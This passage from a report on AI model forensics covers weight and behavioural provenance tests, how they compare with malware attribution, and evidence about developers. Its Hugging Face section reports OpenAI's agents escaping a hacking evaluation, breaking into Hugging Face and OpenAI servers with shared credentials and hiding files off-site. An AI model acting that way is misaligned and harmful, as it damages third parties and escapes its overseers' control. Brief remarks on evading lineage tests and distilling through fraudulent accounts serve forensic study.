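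These p-values are less reliable than those from Zhu and colleagues' first test, because they use random noise to approximate a pair of unrelated models. Li and colleagues warn against treating 10⁻²⁶⁰ as stronger evidence than 10⁻²⁰. They show that their method tells seeds apart better than four earlier methods, but those four don't include Zhu and colleagues' test, which also concerns the initialisation. The method also assumes that position 10 in one model corresponds to position 10 in the other. An adversary could probably defeat it by renumbering the positions throughout the network, at least in the form that uses the hidden layer.

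### When the suspect's weights are not available

A company that copies a model may offer the copy without letting outsiders examine its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test designed for this situation.

The analyst sends the same several hundred or several thousand short random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and records how often the two produce the same next token. This share of matches is weak evidence by itself, because any two competent models will often agree. The analyst therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are known not to be its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more often than with that control. The analyst declares the models related only after rejecting every one of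 these hypotheses, with a correction that keeps the total risk of a chance result at 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. In most trials, the test had to search the whole collection for a model's parent. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real relationships. When the researchers named the suspected parent in advance, almost none of the reported relationships were false.

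The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four control models, picked at random from a varied collection that included medical and coding models, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. Two unrelated coding models may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general chatbot, and if the controls include no other coding models, this agreement looks like descent.

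Sending more prompts doesn't solve the problem. In the varied collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 95% to 92%. A larger sample also reveals small similarities that are real but have nothing to do with ancestry. The p-value concerns whether one model resembles another more than the controls do, and inferring descent from that resemblance requires an assumption. Nikolić and colleagues also do not consider suspects who know about the test and alter their model's replies to evade it.

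A developer that has kept records of its own training can do better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the palimpsest, a scraped and reused parchment that still bears traces of older writing. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so the order is random, and a model with no connection to that training run can't reflect that order.

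Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to test the null hypothesis that a suspect model is independent of a particular training run. They take a sample of the original training texts and measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. Then they check whether texts that came later in training tend to have higher probabilities. Subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the same texts helps, because some texts are easier for any model to predict. The p-values are exact because every order of the training texts is equally probable under the null hypothesis, which is similar to the reason they are exact in Zhu and colleagues' first test.

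The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable with enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers have published the training data in order. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results, where detection failed, came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

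The test also exposed an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the model matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

An analyst who has only some text, and no access to the model that wrote it, can show much less. One approach counts how many short phrases in the text also occur in each part of the training data. For an unaltered Pythia model, 640,000 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.30, and 6.4 million gave 0.002. A single social media account has too little text for this test. The other approach repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. This needs only a few hundred tokens,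 but somebody has to pay for the retraining. In experiments with very small models, it stopped working when the suspect had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

Few people know the order of a model's training data, which limits any test based on that order. Most developers don't publish their data, so they could run the test privately but could not easily let anyone else check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless portion of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

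### After heavy further training

All these methods depend on a signal that further training might gradually erase. Zhu and colleagues could still identify Llemma after such training, which is reassuring, but their p-value was at the limit of the computer's arithmetic, so it doesn't show how much of the signal was left.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) scores the similarity of two models on a scale where 1 means identical and independent models score near 0. The method multiplies each block's outgoing weights by its incoming ones, so the order of the hidden units doesn't affect the result. It then subtracts a pattern common to all trained networks of this kind and compares what remains. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against Llama 2, and Vicuna scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had much longer additional training, scored 0.336. Zhu and colleagues' test did not show this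 large difference, because it gave Vicuna and Code Llama the same p-value.

Even so, 0.336 is far above the scores of seven unrelated models with the same architecture, none of which exceeded 0.0004. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model in the comparison. With seven comparisons, the formula for shuffled copies can't give a p-value below 1/8, or 0.125. The formula uses only the rank of the score, so the size of the gap doesn't lower the p-value. More comparisons could lower it, but few independent models exist for most architectures.

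Other 2026 work supports this. Li and colleagues took a small model trained on web pages and continued its training on either children's stories or program code. Their method still matched it to the earlier version, while four older methods failed on the model trained further on code. Tong et al. report that seed traces survive prolonged training and changes of subject. In 2025, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two OLMo models that had trained on another 544 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens after the part whose data order was being tested. Both still showed traces of that order, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴, although the second required 256 million tokens of queries.

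The signal seems to fade slowly, and in ordinary cases an analyst with the weights can expect to find it. The evidence is thin in places, because it relies heavily on Llama 2 and a few other public families, and the fully controlled experiments used very small models. Nobody has established how much additional training it would take to erase the signal from a large model. The cost of that training offers some protection, since a company that had to retrain a copy so thoroughly would save little by copying.

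Deliberate erasure may reduce performance less. In one experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury changed the weights to lower the similarity score. Lowering it to the threshold for unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and keeping it reliably below that threshold reduced performance by 12%. They don't claim that a different attack or a larger model would give similar figures.

### Why distilled models pass as independent

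Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model, or student, as independent of its teacher (the model it imitates), however well it learns. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which are the same whatever order the teacher's hidden units are in, so it can't learn that order. The order of the student's own units depends on its initialisation. When the analyst shuffles the teacher's units, the real teacher is therefore no more likely than the shuffled copies to match the student closely. The test will give an unremarkable p-value, which is the correct result because the student has inherited no weights.

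Thakur and Khoury confirmed this on a small scale by training three student models to imitate small versions of GPT-2. The students agreed with their teachers' predictions slightly more often after training, but their average lineage score was 0.002, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models.

Some models described as distilled can still be traced through their weights. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, as a relative of the original, and their test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³. This would be expected if its developers had started it from some of GPT-2's layers instead of from random numbers. The test also recognised the new layers in the Vicuna experiment, which did start from random numbers, but those layers had learned to reproduce what a particular layer did inside the network. Training a student that way requires the teacher's weights, which a customer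 of a closed model doesn't have. The customer can train a student only to copy the model's final outputs.

Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. A good student model should agree with its teacher more often than with any control model, so Nikolić and colleagues' test might well report it as a derivative. That result would seem to support a complaint about distillation, but it wouldn't show that the student had inherited anything, or even that distillation had occurred. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real fine-tune.

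Their own test might in principle detect distillation. A student's training text depends on the teacher, and the teacher depends on the order of its data, so the student isn't strictly independent of the teacher's training run and could carry some trace of that order. The trace would probably be very hard to find, given how faint it is in text that comes directly from the original model.

Writing style doesn't settle a model's origin either. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, report that they can distinguish models by their writing even when the models are distilled or are light adaptations of the same base, though less well once they alter the wording and other surface features. But recognising a distilled model's writing is different from knowing which model it was distilled from. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language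 Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data can still have recognisably different styles, and that changing the random seed can be enough to cause this. A student model may therefore write differently from its teacher, while an unrelated company's model trained on much the same web pages may write rather like the teacher.

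## Where does weight forensics differ from malware and intrusion analysis?

An analyst who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether they share ancestry, even after extensive further training. Analysts comparing two pieces of malware seldom get such a firm answer, but they often have more material to compare and can get other people's samples more easily.

### Error rates

An auditor who runs Zhu and colleagues' first test knows in advance how often it will wrongly link two independent models, because training starts from random weights. Programmers don't write code at random, and two programs may look alike just because they do the same job.

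Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) for breaking into iPhones. Two of them used flaws that hackers had also used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Kaspersky researcher Boris Larin said in The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026) that shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship. The details of both flaws had long been public, and according to Kaspersky's *Coruna*, other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code.

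Kaspersky therefore compared the code itself. One of the kit's five kernel exploits, which attack the core of the operating system, was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. Kaspersky (2026) was "confident" that the same author created the kernel exploits in both. This expert judgement is probably good, but it cannot be given a sound error rate because nobody knows how often two unrelated teams would write similar code to attack the same flaw in the same phones. Even if one exploit was built from the other's source code, their authors may differ, because someone else could have bought or stolen that code and updated it.

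An investigator who compares weights can report how often the method would produce a false match, whereas one who compares malware has to describe the resemblance and argue against innocent explanations, which takes experience. Rid and Buchanan call technical attribution "an art as much as a science" for this reason.

Weights are less of an advantage when a copier has disguised them or offers the model only through a service, because the tests for those cases are less reliable. An exact p-value can also mislead, because two developers who used the same code and seed would start with identical weights, and their models would probably test as related even though neither had copied anything. Malware analysts also have one practically exact comparison, since two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

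### Reused tools and reused models

Google Threat Intelligence Group found the Coruna exploit kit three times in 2025, with a different user each time. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. In the summer, the same code appeared on hacked Ukrainian websites, and Google linked those attacks to a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year, thieves operating from China had put the kit on many fake financial websites. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these users, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the kit may have originated in a leaked US government framework, which would add a fourth party, though this is tentative.

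An analyst who recognised the code in the summer and blamed February's customer would have accused the wrong people. An operator's additions to a tool are often better evidence than the tool itself. In the Chinese campaign, the exploits had comments in native English, but the program they installed wrote its logs in Chinese and stole from cryptocurrency wallets, which surveillance companies' products don't normally do. The program also used the word "lazarus" as the seed for generating domain names, but this is weak evidence of a link to the North Korean hackers of that name, because anyone could have chosen the word.

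People reuse models too, often with permission. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming editor, launched the coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute used to make the final model went into the base, though the company had reason to prefer a low figure.

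Moonshot congratulated Cursor on the launch, even though Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 had looked like concealed copying. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* recounts that Cursor later described its training recipe for Composer 2 in a paper and used the same recipe for Composer 2.5.

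Comparing the weights of Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 would very likely have linked the two models, but it would not have shown whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5. An analyst who concluded from the match that Moonshot had trained Composer 2 would also have been wrong. Finding that an unknown model is based on an open-weight one rules out few possible developers, whereas a match with weights that their owner never released rules out nearly everyone, much as the modules shared by Stuxnet and Duqu did.

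Reuse is harder to disguise in weights than in code. A programmer can study an exploit and write another that does the same thing but shares no code with it. The closest equivalent for a model is distillation, but that means training new weights instead of disguising old ones.

### One leak, many intrusions

Google's analysts needed more than one encounter with Coruna to describe it. In February they captured only parts of one attack. In the summer they collected three of the exploits that attack the phone's browser before the server shut down. They got the rest from the fake financial websites, where one of the operators had carelessly installed a debugging version that left the exploits and their internal code names readable. Google also learned the kit's name from that version.

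Someone who leaks a model may do it only once. miqudev uploaded a single model in three sizes, and no more careless second leak has followed. Intrusion analysts rely heavily on clustering incidents, which is impossible with only one leak. Investigators therefore need to save the evidence around a leak at once, before someone deletes the account or edits the page.

One file may be enough to establish a model's lineage, though, because an analyst can run the model as often as she likes. Miqu already matched Llama 2 so closely that a second leak would have helped only with identifying the leaker.

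There are exceptions in both fields. Some intruders build a tool for one job and never reuse it. Some developers release a series of models, and an analyst who suspects that a company conceals its base models can compare the whole series. A publisher who posted several companies' models from related accounts would leave a trail much like an intruder's.

### Who holds the original

Google published its findings with hashes of the malicious files, the addresses of websites that had delivered the kit, and rules that other defenders could use to search for it. Some of the links still worked, so Kaspersky, a rival firm, could collect, decrypt and analyse all the components. Because it already had the Triangulation exploit from its own investigation, it could then test a connection that, in Larin's view, the public evidence had not supported.

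Nobody outside Mistral could compare Miqu's weights with a reference copy. With a closed model, the company under suspicion holds the only reference copy, and it can decline to make the comparison or keep the result private. If a leaked model gave dangerous advice and several companies denied having trained it, each company could check its own weights in an afternoon, but the public could not verify any of the denials.

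A claim of authorship is no easier to verify. An impostor could fine-tune the leaked file slightly and present the result as the original. The test would correctly find that the two files were related but could not show which came first. If the real developer had deposited a hash of its weights with a third party before the leak, it could later produce the matching file as evidence that it had the weights first.

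The developer could also let an independent auditor make the comparison confidentially. The developer might not need to disclose the whole model, because a close match in a single block can be very strong evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor and believe that the block came from the model in question.

This difficulty disappears when the suspected original is an open-weight model. It is less severe when outsiders can query the suspected original and compare its answers with the leaked model's, but this gives them only behavioural evidence. Malware isn't always available to outsiders either. For example, readers of Shields's affidavit can't examine the foreign agency's program whose password nearly matched the one at Bangladesh Bank.

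### Who could have made it

Training a frontier model from scratch takes so much computing power that few organisations can do it. An investigator therefore has a short list of possible developers before comparing any weights. Malware investigators have no such list, because a student with a laptop can write malware. Analysts have made an exception for unusually elaborate malware, as when Rid and Buchanan argued that few governments could have built Stuxnet.

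That exception has become less reliable. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a malware framework for attacking cloud computers that at first looked like the product of an advanced group. Its developer had left a directory open on a server, and planning documents there described more than 30 weeks of work for three teams. But Check Point's analysts had watched the malware grow much faster than the plan allowed. They found that an AI model had written the plan, apparently for a single person who then had an AI system carry it out. The earliest document was dated 27 November 2025. By 4 December the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

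Without the open directory, Check Point would probably have kept looking for an organisation. Its later *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) calls the results indistinguishable from a professional team's engineering. An investigator can no longer infer a large budget from polished code alone. The argument from capacity still applies well to Stuxnet, because its developers needed centrifuges to test the code on, and an AI system that writes code can't supply those.

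AI assistance has not made a large training run similarly cheap, but open-weight models let a developer skip the most expensive part. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is a strong coding model built on a base that Cursor did not train. An investigator who estimated the cost of training it from scratch and then looked for companies with that much computing power might have overlooked Cursor. It is therefore safer to establish a model's lineage before asking who could have done the remaining work. The argument also applies only to developers, because uploading a stolen model takes only an internet connection and running an exploit kit takes only enough money or luck to obtain one.

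### Traces of the programmer

A compiler turns a programmer's source code into instructions for the machine. The compiled program may still contain the names of the source files, the folder they were in and the time of compilation. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) investigated whether a compiled program also preserves the programmer's style.

They used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everybody solves the same problems, and chose 100 programmers with nine C++ programs each. They compiled the programs, partly reversed the compilation with software tools, and extracted about 705,000 features, of which they kept the 53 that best told the programmers apart. They trained a classifier on eight programs by each person, then had it assign the ninth to one of the 100. The ninth solved a problem that was not in the training set, so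 the classifier couldn't simply recognise the task. The classifier was right 96% of the time with 100 programmers and 83% of the time with 600.

Accuracy was lower in more realistic conditions. It was 65% for 50 programmers whose code came from GitHub. Removing symbols, the names that the compiler leaves in a program, lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on the contest data. Most of the experiments also assumed that the real author was among the candidates. When Caliskan and colleagues tested 900 programs by 100 programmers who were not in the training set, the classifier still assigned every program to someone in that set, though usually with low confidence. Setting a minimum confidence could reject many of these false matches, but it would also reject some correct ones.

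In *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) repeated the ten-year-old study with its original software and got 63% accuracy for 100 programmers. One of the tools, a disassembler called ndisasm, treats every byte in a file as an instruction, including bytes that are really text or other data. Ali and colleagues examined the features that mattered most to the classifier and found that 29 of the 33 from ndisasm were misread data of this kind. Six contained source filenames, one of which included the contestant's username and so identified the programmer directly.

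When Ali and colleagues restricted ndisasm to the part of each file that holds code, accuracy for groups of 20 programmers fell from 82% to 68%. That is still far better than the 5% expected from guessing, so some style probably survives. The replication doesn't prove that the original result was inflated to the same degree, because Ali and colleagues did not have the original dataset, used contest entries from a longer period and kept 200 features instead of 53. But 35 of the original 53 features also came from ndisasm, so the original 96% is hard to rely on.

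A username in a filename would be an excellent lead in a real investigation, but it is a different kind of evidence from style and much easier to plant. An investigator who receives only a name and a percentage from a classifier can't tell which kind of evidence it used. Ali and colleagues also found that accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% between groups of 20, which the average conceals, and they warn that a mistaken match can harm the person wrongly identified.

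Later researchers have tried to make the problem more realistic. *OCEAN* (2024) presents a method for compiled code that needs no fixed list of candidates and uses data from large open-source projects. Disguise is still a difficulty, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who hide their style or imitate someone else's can drastically reduce the accuracy of authorship recognition. VoidLink's developer may have hidden their style unintentionally. The source code closely followed an AI-generated set of coding rules, and when Check Point Research gave the same documents to a model, it produced similar code. The style of such a program may reflect the rules and the model more than the person.

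A model's weights are produced by training, not written by hand, so they don't carry a programmer's style. The nearest equivalent is the traces of a random seed, which identify a training run rather than a person. Weights also contain no build path or date, though the files that come with them sometimes do, in a header or a settings file. An investigator can examine those files with the malware analyst's methods and the same caution about planted clues.

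### The differences side by side

| Property | Malware and intrusions | Model weights | Main exceptions | Consequence for the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Experts usually judge how much a similarity means | Some tests give an exact p-value for shared ancestry | Disguised models and hosted services; identical malware files | Report the p-value for lineage only, and argue separately for the developer |
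| Reuse | Groups share, sell and steal tools | Developers build on open-weight models, often with permission | Tools and weights that few people ever had | Do not treat the maker of a tool or base model as the operator or final developer |
| Number of incidents | Intruders often return and make new mistakes | A leak may be a single upload | One-off malware; series of related models | Save the evidence around a leak immediately |
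| Access to the original | Defenders exchange samples and can repeat each other's work | The developer of a closed model holds the only reference copy | Open-weight models; malware that governments keep secret | Ask for an independent comparison and proof that the original predates the leak |
| Capacity | Many people can write malware, and AI helps one person do a team's work | Few organisations can train a frontier model from scratch | Malware that needs rare equipment; models built on an open base | Establish lineage before estimating who had the means |
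| Personal traces | Programs may keep paths, dates and some coding style | The numbers keep traces of a training run but of no individual | Metadata in accompanying files; AI-written malware | Look for people in the surrounding files and accounts, and allow for planted clues |

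## What evidence outside the weights can identify a developer?

Tests on Miqu's weights traced the model to Llama 2, but no test on them could have identified the person who uploaded the file. To identify a publisher, or a developer when the original model is unavailable, an investigator needs records that other people keep. In Rid and Buchanan's scheme, these records belong to the operational and strategic layers. For a model, operational evidence includes the accounts, access logs, payments and network addresses that people left behind while training, copying or uploading it, along with anything insiders know. Strategic evidence concerns who had the chips, data, staff and reason to make the model.

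Operational records are usually scattered among different holders. When someone uploads a leaked model to a sharing site, anyone can read the account name and the dates in the repository's history. The site probably also has the account's email address and the network addresses it logged in from. The model's owner may have a log of who received a copy. If the uploader rented a server, the company that owns it may have the uploader's card number. Police can demand these records, as Shields did with his 100 or so search warrants, but a researcher or a rival company can only ask for them.

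Most of that evidence concerns the publisher. A developer has bills for rented chips, contracts for data, and employees who know what they worked on. An employee may be the quickest source on who trained a model, but may also have a grudge or have seen only part of the project. An employee's account is more believable if it includes a detail investigators can check, such as an internal project name that also appears in the model's settings file.

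### Anthropic's case against three laboratories

A company that runs a closed model has detailed records of how people use it. In its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic used such records to accuse three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

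Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. The proxy customer's name and address may therefore never appear on an account.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence". It lists correlated IP addresses, request metadata (information that accompanies a request, as opposed to its text) and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The details differ by laboratory:

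- **DeepSeek:** Accounts sent identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Request metadata led to specific researchers.
- **Moonshot:** The campaign used hundreds of accounts and several routes to Claude. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** Anthropic relied on request metadata and infrastructure, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

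As in intrusion analysis, the method is to group the activity first and look for a name afterwards. Shared payments and timing are good evidence that one party controls a group of accounts, but that party may be a reseller. If a proxy service paid for a thousand accounts with one card, its unrelated customers would look like a single actor.

The case for naming each laboratory therefore depends heavily on the metadata, and Anthropic hasn't published any. A researcher's name typed into a form would be weak evidence, because anyone could type it. A login that only the researcher could use would be much stronger. Readers can't tell which of these Anthropic has, though Anthropic presumably knows.

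Anthropic's totals for distillation traffic are less certain than its identification of the three laboratories. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic must have separated the two to reach its totals, but it doesn't explain how, so the totals could be wrong by a fair amount.

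Anthropic inferred the purpose of the queries from their content and repetition. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is useful training text. Others asked Claude to grade answers against criteria. The 13 million exchanges on coding and tool use are too many to be plausibly explained by a laboratory comparing a rival's model with its own, which might take thousands of questions. The volume of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges proves little, so the type of prompt matters more. Some of those prompts asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Any Chinese laboratory might want such answers, so these prompts help explain the purpose of the queries but do not identify DeepSeek in particular.

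#### What a later model owes to the queries

If Anthropic's account is right, it establishes who sent the queries and probably why, but not how much any later model learned from Claude's answers. The MiniMax campaign is the best case for studying that. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which looks like a deliberate effort to collect the best answers available.

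This evidence does not show which of Claude's answers MiniMax kept, whether they went into the released model or an abandoned experiment, or how good that model would have been without them. A lineage test can't help, because a distilled model inherits no weights. An auditor would need MiniMax's training data and, ideally, a second model trained without Claude's answers.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide too. If each produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, which is only a guess, DeepSeek would have collected 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, reports that Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Even MiniMax's total is tiny by comparison, but developers often use this kind of text late in training, when a small amount of well-chosen material can change a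 model considerably.

Anthropic nevertheless claims that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This may be true, but establishing it requires evidence about the models, which account records can't provide. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because the company supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes progress under those controls look more independent than it is.

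Anthropic's narrower complaint is that the laboratories broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Evidence of who sent the queries is enough to support that complaint. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method.

### The intruder at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face had a detailed record of what an AI system had done on its servers, but did not know which model it was or who was running it.

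Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events, from which it could reconstruct the sequence of the attack and identify the credentials (passwords and access tokens) the intruder had touched. It also thought the software around the model had been adapted from a security research tool.

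The company said it did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model whose user had bypassed its restrictions or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, on its own models with reduced safeguards, to test the models' hacking ability.

Hugging Face could not use the behavioural tests that Nikolić and colleagues developed, because they require an analyst to choose the prompts and it could not prompt its intruder. The record of the attack did not identify the model either, since it was mostly commands, and a command to list the files in a folder is the same whichever model issues it.

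Hugging Face later learned a great deal about the intruder's purpose. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators combined the company's logs with others recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. An ordinary thief with that much access would probably have taken something easier to sell. This choice suggests that someone was running a model on those tests.

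That might have led Hugging Face to a short list of AI developers and research groups. But it published the reconstruction after OpenAI had come forward and contributed to it, so nobody can say how far Hugging Face would have got alone.

#### How the two investigations met

OpenAI did not at first know that it was responsible. According to its August technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's package server, an internal store of software that the agents could use. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

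The next day, they found that the agents had been keeping files in someone's account at an outside storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach. Its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and gives the same explanation of how the company found out. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms the date.

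The matching credentials alone would not have proved a connection. Some of the credentials the agents used had been publicly accessible, so another intruder might have found them, and OpenAI says only that the match made a shared incident possible. The storage account made coincidence much less likely.

The server name is the most interesting of the three because it was in Hugging Face's evidence and belonged to OpenAI. But Hugging Face could not safely have accused OpenAI based on it. Intruders often work through other people's machines, as George did through Karen's, so OpenAI might have been another victim. OpenAI's own agents had in fact broken into its package server, but only OpenAI's internal logs could show that.

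#### What only OpenAI could show

OpenAI could also tell from its records which models had taken part. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out the main part of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, did less. One, for example, read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential that other agents had shared. To Hugging Face, the two models' actions could have looked like the work of one intruder. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the incident with the evaluation group METR, counted about 1,200 agents on a shared message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

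Outsiders rely on the developer to say exactly which of its models were involved. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it described the second as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. Its August report adds that another unreleased model took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, but had different later training. CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings, which is some reassurance.

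OpenAI had the records but had not understood them. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, its staff had linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's models were involved, OpenAI might honestly have said that it had no reason to think so. A developer's denial is therefore worth little unless the developer has searched its logs for the accounts, addresses and times in the victim's evidence.

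OpenAI's admission is easier to believe than Mistral's, because OpenAI was taking the blame for breaking into another company, while Mistral may have gained some publicity by claiming Miqu. The matches with Hugging Face's own evidence also support OpenAI's account.

The search for records would have gone differently if either of Hugging Face's original guesses had been right. If a customer had misused a hosted model, the provider could have searched its logs for the intruder's commands and found the customer's account. If somebody had run an open-weight model on rented machines, the model's developer would have had no logs to search, and investigators would have had to start with the machines' owner.

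### Who had enough computing power?

Investigators can also ask who was able to make a model at all. Computing power is the easiest part of that to put into numbers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate how much a training run used. One starts from the hardware and the other from the model's size and training data. Outsiders with an unidentified file know nothing about the hardware, so they have to use the second:

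training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token. A dense model uses nearly all of its weights for each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each active weight takes part in per token during training. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

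Training a dense model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the threshold of 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

Converting operations into chip time helps show who could afford this. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example in which 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip amount to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, the 100-billion-weight model would take about 6.8 million chip-hours. The table applies the same rate to other models.

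| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 150,000 | 6 days |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 680,000 | 4 weeks |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 million | 9 months |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 68 million | 8 years |

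If an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, 6.8 million hours would cost about $14 million. That rules out hobbyists and most university departments, but many companies and governments could pay it, and they wouldn't need to own any chips. Failed runs, staff and data would raise the real cost. Even so, an estimate of 10²⁵ operations doesn't by itself narrow the suspects to a few famous laboratories.

#### The missing token count

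Investigators who have the weights can count them and can usually tell how many are active. They can't tell how many tokens the model was trained on, because longer training doesn't change the size of the file.

The two models with 3 billion weights in the table are real ones that *ÜberWeb* lists, and one had fifteen times as much training as the other. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected figures for 257 models whose developers had reported the number of weights and training tokens. Chinchilla, an influential earlier model, had 20 training tokens per weight. The median in this collection is about 210 for dense models with 10 to 100 billion weights, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 1,640 per active weight for mixture-of-experts models.

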